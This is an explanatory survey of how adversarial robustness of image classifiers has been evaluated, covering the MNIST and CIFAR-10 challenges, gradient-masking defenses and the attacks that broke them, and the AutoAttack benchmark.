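The first challenge concerned handwritten digits. In *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the organizers published the training code and the design of a network but kept its parameters secret. Entrants sent in altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organizers checked that each image was within the bound and ran the network on it. The best of these black-box attacks left accuracy at 92.76%. The organizers released the parameters in October 2017 and opened a white-box leaderboard the next month. Its successive records were:

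| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | 100-step PGD, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on a logit difference | 88.85% |
| Aug 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| Jan 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.59% |
| Jan 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings combined | 88.56% |
| Feb 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| Aug 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
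| Oct 2019 | First-order attack with quantized gradients | 88.32% |
| Jan 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| Feb 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% |
| Feb 2020 | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% |
| Oct 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The leaderboard lists the 88.06% entry under February 29, 2019, a date that didn't exist, but 2020 fits the order of the other records. The organizers stopped accepting entries in May 2022. All the attacks used the same 10,000 images, so the total fall of 1.62 points means that after nearly four years, attackers could make the classifier misclassify a net 162 more images. The first new record accounted for 77 of them.

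The CIFAR-10 contest followed the same format. According to *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the best black-box attack reduced accuracy to 63.39%. Once the parameters were public, 20-step PGD reduced it to 47.04%, so a contest that kept them secret would have overstated robustness by at least 16 points. In August 2018 one entrant reduced accuracy to 45.21% by adding ten random restarts to PGD, and to 44.71% with the Distributionally Adversarial Attack.

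The MultiTargeted attack lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 44.03%. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues designed it in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) to fix a weakness in the losses PGD usually uses. Those losses mostly raise the wrong class that currently has the highest logit, even if that logit can't exceed the correct class's anywhere in the perturbation set. MultiTargeted runs PGD separately for each wrong class t, increasing the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class.

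The simplest example from Gowal and colleagues has one input value and three classes. One wrong class outscores the correct class at the left end of the permitted interval. The other comes closest at the right end but never outscores it. A standard PGD run that starts in the right half moves toward the right end and fails, so two random starts succeed 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds with two runs. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear classifier, given a convex perturbation set and one run per wrong class. They also found that standard PGD does worse when fewer wrong classes can outscore the correct one, as is likely on a robust network, so it may overstate the robustness of these networks in particular.

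AutoAttack gave nearly the same results a few months later. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports adversarial accuracy of 44.04% for the released CIFAR-10 network and 88.50% for the MNIST one.

### How strong this evidence is

The defense's inventors chose and tuned the attacks behind the original scores, while the later scores came from outsiders who had the parameters, could design an attack for this one network, and got public credit for breaking it. Defensive distillation failed under the same kind of scrutiny in less than a year. Here, after the first few records, each new method broke only a few more images. If thousands of the remaining images had been easy to break, some of these attacks would probably have produced a large drop.

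The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 support this. Three of its four attacks use gradients, with different losses or search strategies. Separately, these three left 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75% of the images correctly classified, and all four together left 44.04%, so the three attacks broke almost exactly the same images. When separate searches keep finding the same items, there are usually few left to find. This argument is weaker if the searches all miss the same items, which could happen here because all three follow gradients.

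The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 it was much weaker than the others and left 53.10% correct, as one would expect if the gradients are informative. On MNIST it was the strongest of the four and left 88.56% correct, while the best gradient attack left 90.57%. This suggests that the MNIST network's gradients are somewhat misleading. They are still of some use, because Gowal and colleagues lowered accuracy to 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its settings. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks has therefore held up fairly well on both networks, if "much better" means better by more than about three points.

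The attacks set only upper bounds on adversarial accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 network's true figure on the test images could be anywhere from 0% to 44.03%. The MNIST figure of 88.00% is probably a little too high even for the attacks already known, because the leaderboard scored each attack separately. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack could lower the figure but not raise it. The evidence also covers only changes within the l∞ bound, and researchers later fooled the same MNIST network with other kinds of changes.

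### From 44% to 75%

A network that scores 44% still misclassifies most images under attack. Later networks have done much better on CIFAR-10 at the same bound, mainly because of more training data and computation. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) added unlabeled photographs to the training set, and the resulting network scored 59.53% under AutoAttack.

The next large gain came from synthetic images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.69%. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much such images help a vision transformer, a network design that needs a lot of data. Trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images, the transformer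 scored 56.85% under 40-step PGD and 77.16% on clean images. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, drawn from a pool of 50 million, these figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well. The gain may be smaller for other designs, since transformers are especially prone to overfitting small datasets.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of scale. Their smaller transformer, trained for 2,000 epochs, scored 71.31% under AutoAttack. A larger one trained for 10,000 epochs scored 74.97%, with clean accuracy of 95.76%.

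*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) examined how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. The best network reached 73.71% adversarial accuracy, but the fitted curves level off at about 90%. The researchers also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled this network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fit. The human study was small, so the exact figure is uncertain. But it casts doubt on the usual assumption that changes of up to 8/255 never alter the correct label, so 100% is probably the wrong target.

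### MeanSparse and the current record

The highest score comes from a modification of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, left its trained parameters alone and inserted a simple operation before each activation function (the part of a layer that, like a ReLU, transforms each number separately). For each channel, meaning one group of related internal values, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The operation replaces any value within ασ of the mean by the mean itself:

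output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise output = a

With μ = 2, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, every value from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the correct label, but an attacker can exploit them. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%.

The operation is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, and they ran two checks on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, accuracy rose from 57.37% to 60.30% at α = 0.20. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalizes changes to the values that the operation would block:

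| ResNet-18 | 50-step PGD | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without MeanSparse | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| α = 0.20 | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| α = 0.35 | 55.50% | 55.26% |

Most of the gain remained, which suggests that at least part of it is real. But the adaptive attack, as Amini and colleagues describe it, still computes gradients through the flat operation, so it may suffer from the masking it is meant to avoid. A stronger test would ignore the operation when computing gradients, then run the resulting images through the complete network. The record gain is only 1.57 points, so even a modest improvement in the attack could remove it. The 75.28% is therefore less reliable than the 73.71% for the unmodified network, although both are only upper bounds on adversarial accuracy.

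*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that MeanSparse was still the top CIFAR-10 entry for this bound on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard's newest models dated from 2024, so others may have done better elsewhere. The large transformer from Wu and colleagues, for example, can't have been listed, because its clean accuracy is higher than that of any of the 98 models Bunzel counted.

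### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images. In the original work, the CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. Bunzel made the same comparison across RobustBench and also found an average loss of 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 that had a published score for exactly the same design with ordinary training.

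The loss of clean accuracy is smaller for the best recent models. MeanSparse scores 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. It still misclassifies about 6.4% of clean images instead of 0.5%, or nearly 13 times as many. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. Bunzel found no published score for MeanSparse's exact design with ordinary training, which would separate the effect of design from that of adversarial training.

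Two figure captions in Bunzel's paper conflict with its text and tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy. The text and tables give 75.28% for the highest robust accuracy and an average of 87.49% for clean accuracy. The captions are probably wrong, since 75.28% matches the value that Amini and colleagues published.

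## Twenty-two published defenses tested again in 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked nine defenses, including adversarial training. These were the defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, a second team tested thirteen newer defenses. Most of the inventors had designed attacks against their own defenses, but the team found stronger attacks on all thirteen.

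### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. They found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defense runs a long loop of computations before it classifies the image. The derivative of such a loop is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.2 to about 8 × 10⁷.

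| Defense | What it does | Gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie unusually far from their neighbors inside the network | Shattered | 5% |
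| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar computer-generated one | Vanishing | 55% |

The datasets and bounds differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" presented its measure as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense.

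Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker get around shattered gradients. A network computes its answer in a forward pass from input to output, and its gradient in a backward pass that multiplies the derivatives of the steps in reverse order. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged but, on the backward pass, replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. JPEG compression, for example, returns an image that looks much like the original, so the attacker can treat it as a function that changes nothing and has a derivative of 1. Each gradient is then slightly wrong and the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well worked far worse, and failed completely against PixelDefend, probably because the attack then targets a different classifier.

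Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients by averaging them. If a defense applies a random transformation t before the classifier f, the attacker looks for an image x that fools f(t(x)) on average over t. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so a few random draws at each step give a usable estimate. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning.

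Random resizing and padding shows why a large number of random choices offers little protection. The defense scales an image to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and places it at random on a 331-pixel canvas, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its inventors attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. EOT draws new combinations at each step instead of going through all of them, and the resulting changes to the image also work on combinations it never drew. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

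When gradients vanish, the attacker can change variables. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given an input, the defense searches for the z whose image is closest to it, then classifies G(z). An attacker can't usefully differentiate through that search, so Athalye and colleagues searched over z themselves for an image G(z) that was close to the original but misclassified. A perfect search by the defense would return such an image unchanged. They found one every time, with changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

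But Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect and returns a slightly different image, which the classifier usually labels correctly, so the attack failed on the defense as published. BPDA then lowered accuracy to 55%, which is why this defense counts as only partly broken. The remaining accuracy is probably due more to the inaccurate search than to the principle behind the defense. BPDA was also the attack that broke PixelDefend, so the change of variables broke none of the nine defenses as published.

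### Thermometer encoding before and after

Thermometer encoding was designed to break the nearly linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues believed makes networks vulnerable. With ten levels, a color value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a one for each threshold from 0.1 to 0.6 that it exceeds. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. The encoding's derivative is therefore zero between thresholds and undefined at them.

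Because PGD can't run on such inputs, the inventors built their own gradient attack for the encoded values. Under this attack, the network was 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ bound of 0.031 (about 8/255). When they also trained the network against the attack, accuracy rose to 80%, far above any other result at the time.

Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding on the forward pass. On the backward pass, they replaced the k-th digit with a ramp:

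min( max(x − k/10, 0), 1 )

The ramp is zero below the threshold and rises with a slope of 1 above it. (The paper says that rounding the ramp down recovers the original digit. It should say up, but the error doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slope.) At x = 0.66, the first six digits have a slope of 1 and the last four have a slope of 0, so the classifier's gradient now reaches the pixel.

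| Network | Inventors' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The inventors' attack was too weak to find the worst inputs during training, so the network never learned to handle them.

In the original paper, an attack with full access to the network left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made on a different network and transferred to this one lowered it to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse.

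### The two survivors

Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the published claims for adversarial training or for cascade adversarial training, a variant that trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made for a first one. Neither method adds rounding, randomness or a long loop to the classifier, so ordinary gradient attacks work as intended. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the tests for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

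The claim for the cascade network held up because it was modest. The network's inventors had used a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Mądry and colleagues' method gives over 70% at the same bound.

### Robust or merely obscure

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached much the same conclusion at almost the same time. They distinguish a model's adversarial risk, which is its average loss on the worst member of each perturbation set, from the surrogate risk, which is its average loss on whatever one particular attack finds. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

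obscurity = adversarial risk − surrogate risk

If the loss counts errors, obscurity equals measured accuracy minus true accuracy. A better attack gives a lower bound on it. If the first attack leaves 75% accuracy and the second leaves 10%, true accuracy is at most 10%, so the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points.

Uesato and colleagues argue that obscurity is easier to judge in advance than robustness. They judge it by asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if there were any. They chose four defenses for which the answer seemed to be no and one, adversarial training, for which it seemed to be yes, then attacked all five.

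Three of the five attacks used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs no derivatives. SPSA picks a random direction v and runs the model at x + dv and x − dv, where the step dv moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount d. It then uses the difference in loss to estimate the slope along v. Averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient, which the attack uses to step and project as PGD does. Rounding doesn't stop SPSA because the method measures the effect of a finite change instead of an infinitely small one.

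| Defense | Earlier type of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% (SPSA) |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75% | 0% (PGD) |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | 1% (averaged gradients) |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% (SPSA) |

(ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The bound was 2/255 there and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.)

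All five predictions were right. The denoiser had won a public competition against more than 100 black-box attacks, but its inventors' "white-box" test had attacked the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues defeated it with an existing attack, PGD, by running it on the denoiser and classifier together.

For adversarial training, SPSA did worse than PGD, as expected when gradients are informative. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. The two teams each built their own version of PixelDefend, and BPDA reduced its accuracy to 9% while SPSA reduced it to 10%. It is unlikely that two such different attacks would give nearly the same result because of a shared mistake.

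### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

After 2018, most researchers accepted that a defense must be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defense is fixed and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defense papers with such a test grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" is too high for their own sample, since they report that four of the thirteen papers had no adaptive evaluation.

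They chose defenses accepted at one of three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and took only one when several relied on the same idea. They fixed the list before attacking and reported every result. But they chose for variety, not at random, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. The researchers behind twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the findings.

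These results are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where the bound was 0.01:

| Defense | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |
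| Asymmetrical adversarial training, separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

Several networks remained partly robust. The mixup network kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but it had 42.5% without the defense, so mixup contributed almost nothing. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, seems to have made its network more robust. That network had never trained on adversarial examples, yet Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, even with the reconstruction step removed.

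### A detector that caught only unusual attacks

*The Odds are Odd*, a defense from 2019, tries to detect adversarial examples. It measures the predicted class's lead over every other class in the logits, adds random noise to the image, and measures again. If the lead shrinks too much, the detector rejects the image.

Suppose noise shrinks an ordinary photograph's lead from 10 to 9, a loss of 1. PGD pushes confidence as high as it can, so its example's lead might drop from 40 to 25, a loss of 15. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its example might lead by only 0.1 and trail by 5 under noise, a loss of 5.1. A threshold of 3 would catch both attacks and let the photograph through.

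The paper that proposed the defense tested it against an adaptive attack, which combined PGD with EOT so that the adversarial example would survive the noise. This kept the lead high under noise but did not stop PGD from producing a suspiciously large lead without noise. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal instead. They picked an unaltered image x* from another class and searched for a permitted change to x that gave it the same logits:

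minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

An adversarial example whose logits match those of an ordinary image also has an ordinary lead. An attack that matched logits this way always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version with ten noise sources. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the examples, though it flagged some unaltered images.

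### A loss that could rise without the attack succeeding

Asymmetrical adversarial training looked much stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It trains one detector per class to accept images of that class and reject altered images of other classes. In one version, the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, if that score is high enough. The inventors' adaptive attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes.

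Maximizing the highest wrong score can fail even with unlimited changes to the image. Suppose the correct detector scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 3. Adding 4 to every score raises the attacker's objective from 3 to 7, but the correct class still wins by 9 to 7. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized the difference between a chosen wrong class and its strongest rival. Once the chosen class was ahead, they raised its score further so that the defense wouldn't reject the image. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

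The other version labels the image with a separate classifier, then uses the detector for the predicted class to decide whether to accept it. The inventors' attack on this version first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever incorrect class's detector scored highest. If the classifier had labeled a cat as a truck, the attack might raise the dog detector's score, even though the defense would use only the truck detector. Choosing one target class for both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

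Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Defensive distillation had been tested with a loss that was hard to optimize. An inconsistent loss is a more fundamental problem, because even a perfect optimizer may return an image that the defense handles correctly.

### Why the inventors' own attacks were too weak

Many of the papers tested their defense with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out what their own defense required. The ME-Net paper used BPDA for the reconstruction but didn't average the gradients over the random pixel deletions. It restarted the attack many times instead, which doesn't help if every step follows a noisy gradient. The mixup paper ran several attacks separately and averaged the finished images, when it should have averaged the gradients at each step.

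Other failures were more basic. The ensemble diversity paper used several attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and took only ten steps, each one tenth of the bound. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three repetitions to 7%. An attack developed after the defense came out, which follows the boundary between right and wrong answers, reduced it to 0%.

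Complicated attacks also made some evaluations unreliable. The original evaluation of one detector used an attack that combined four goals in a single loss, two of them without usable derivatives. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then ran a binary search along the line between it and the original image until they found a point that passed both of the detector's tests. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original evaluations and used only known tools, so they conclude that the evaluations failed because of poor methods rather than a lack of technology.

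They also warn against copying their attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defense that stops it. They think no automated tool can test every defense thoroughly. That is probably true of a fixed program, but less certain for AI agents that can read a paper and its code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) proposes a benchmark for agents that test defenses, and calls it hard but not intractable for the language models of the time. The task suits automation in one respect, since claimed breaks are easy to check.

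### What a credible evaluation must show

A failed attack is inconclusive by itself, so testers need ways to check that the attack works. Carlini and colleagues list results that any working attack should produce. Several of the re-tested defenses had violated them:

| Expected result | A defense that violated it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to chance level or below when the bound is very large | Error-correcting codes: nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 |
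| White-box attacks beat transferred examples | Thermometer encoding: 80% left against 67% |
| More steps no longer lower accuracy | Ensemble diversity: 20% at 50 steps, 10% at 250 |
| Gradient attacks beat random guessing | A generative digit classifier: random changes cut accuracy below 50% after gradient attacks had failed |

With no bound on the changes it can make, an attack should succeed on every image. If it succeeds on only 90%, the attack has a fault. For unbounded attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the changes instead of the success rate. To check that an attack has taken enough steps, they suggest doubling the number and seeing whether it succeeds on more images. An attack with many steps should also succeed more often than one with a single step.

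Other checks isolate parts of the defense. If the defense uses randomness, the tester can fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then works. If it adds a rounding step, the tester can put the same step in front of an undefended network, which the attack should still break. Testers also need to try any new attack on models already known to be weak.

The list can reveal a bad evaluation, but satisfying every item doesn't prove that an evaluation is good. Carlini and colleagues call the items neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that Mądry and colleagues' defense doesn't satisfy all of them. They also estimate that only one paper re-tests older defenses for every ten that propose new ones, so most defenses will probably never be tested by anyone but their inventors.

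### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct test of an attack. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random altered versions from inside the perturbation set, usually 999, and one more from a corner of it.
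2. Run them and the original image through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inside points and one for the corner point. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

The corner point is within the bound and has a different label, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The attack can succeed by finding that point or any other that crosses the new boundary. Its score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They keep the defended layers because any masking would usually occur there. They also try random guessing on the same classifier, because if guessing often succeeds, the test is too easy to be informative.

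Defenses with a detector need two tests. In the first, the detector accepts the planted example. In the second, the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One, a 2021 training method by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it scored only 0.04 on planted examples because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other was a detector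 with a reported accuracy of 99%, which a new attack cut to below 12%.

All thirteen defenses were much weaker than reported, so the eleven failures show that the test catches most bad evaluations, but not how often it would reject a sound one. Even a strong attack can fail the test if the tester makes the planted example too hard to reach. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a hard version, easing it until the attack succeeds, and then comparing the result with random guessing. This leaves the tester some discretion. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95 even though they had broken their defenses, so the true accuracy of those four defenses may be even lower than measured.

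Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked correctly, but EMPIR, the paper that proposed the defense, used it to move images away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not catch this mistake because its new classifier always labels the unaltered image correctly.

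## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one standard test for every model

Tailoring an attack to a model takes skilled work. AutoAttack takes less work, because anyone can run it on an image classifier without deciding how to attack it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. For almost every model they tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure. AutoAttack then became the basis of the RobustBench leaderboard. Later attacks have lowered accuracy further, but mostly by about a tenth of a percentage point.

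### Why the test has no settings

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the existing guidelines from Carlini and colleagues for testing a defense could overstate its robustness. They attributed this to how the attacks were tuned. Anyone who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a loss and the numbers of steps and restarts, and the best choices differ between defenses. The defense's inventor usually makes these choices and has little reason to keep tuning the attack once the robustness score is high.

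Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. Most papers also relied on PGD or a weaker attack, so a defense could pass just by stopping PGD. AutoAttack therefore combines two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks that search in other ways, and runs all four with fixed settings. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defense and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

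### PGD with an automatic step size

Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with a step of 2ε, which is wide enough to cross the whole permitted range of a color value, and shortens it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
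- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255 the first steps are 16 brightness levels long, and seven halvings would reduce them to an eighth of a level. This lets the search explore the perturbation set with long steps before refining the best candidate with short ones. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the search from changing direction abruptly.

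Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without this carry-over. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was small, with accuracy falling to 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most successful fixed version. APGD's main advantage is that it doesn't require a search for a step size.

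### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The second version of APGD replaces cross-entropy with the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR). Write z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits. Then

DLR = −( z_y − largest logit among the other classes ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the correct class's lead, as in the Carlini-Wagner loss. The denominator is also a difference of logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. The logits 6, 2 and 0 give a loss of −4/6, or about −0.67, and so do 600, 200 and 0. Since this scaling doesn't change the loss on any image, it doesn't change the gradient either, apart from rounding. Inflated logits like those defensive distillation produced therefore can't mask the gradient.

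The denominator uses the third logit because the second would make the loss useless. While the classifier is right, z_y is the largest logit, so the ratio would always be −1 and its gradient zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that aims at one wrong class t at a time:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎) )

Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids the same problem when t is itself the third-ranked class.

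The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across the 43 models, APGD left 54.00% accuracy on average with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. The last two are close on average, but on individual models the Carlini-Wagner loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

### FAB and Square Attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed bound. At each step, FAB uses gradients to approximate the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image, then moves toward that boundary while staying close to the original image. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the change is within ε.

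Square Attack uses no gradients. It recolors randomly placed squares in the image, runs the network, and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error. AutoAttack includes it mainly to catch models with masked gradients.

AutoAttack first runs APGD once with the cross-entropy loss. It then runs two targeted attacks, APGD with the DLR loss and FAB, against nine wrong classes each, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Each of these runs takes 100 steps. Finally, Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries. Each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as correct only if it survives all four.

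### More than 50 models tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers. It gave 48 of them a lower score than the published one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The remaining model scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with a published 52.81%, a difference of three images in 10,000. Its developers had tested it with an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

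They adapted the attacks for models with random components, mainly by averaging each gradient over 20 computations. All nine tests of these models also gave lower scores than the published ones, seven by more than 10 points.

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why AutoAttack needs several attacks. The rows carry the names of the researchers who proposed each network, and the numbers are percentages of images still classified correctly:

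| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

Cross-entropy barely worked on Atzmon's network, where most of the gradient was exactly zero. FAB broke no images on Xiao's network, whose accuracy under the attack stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks and was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack.

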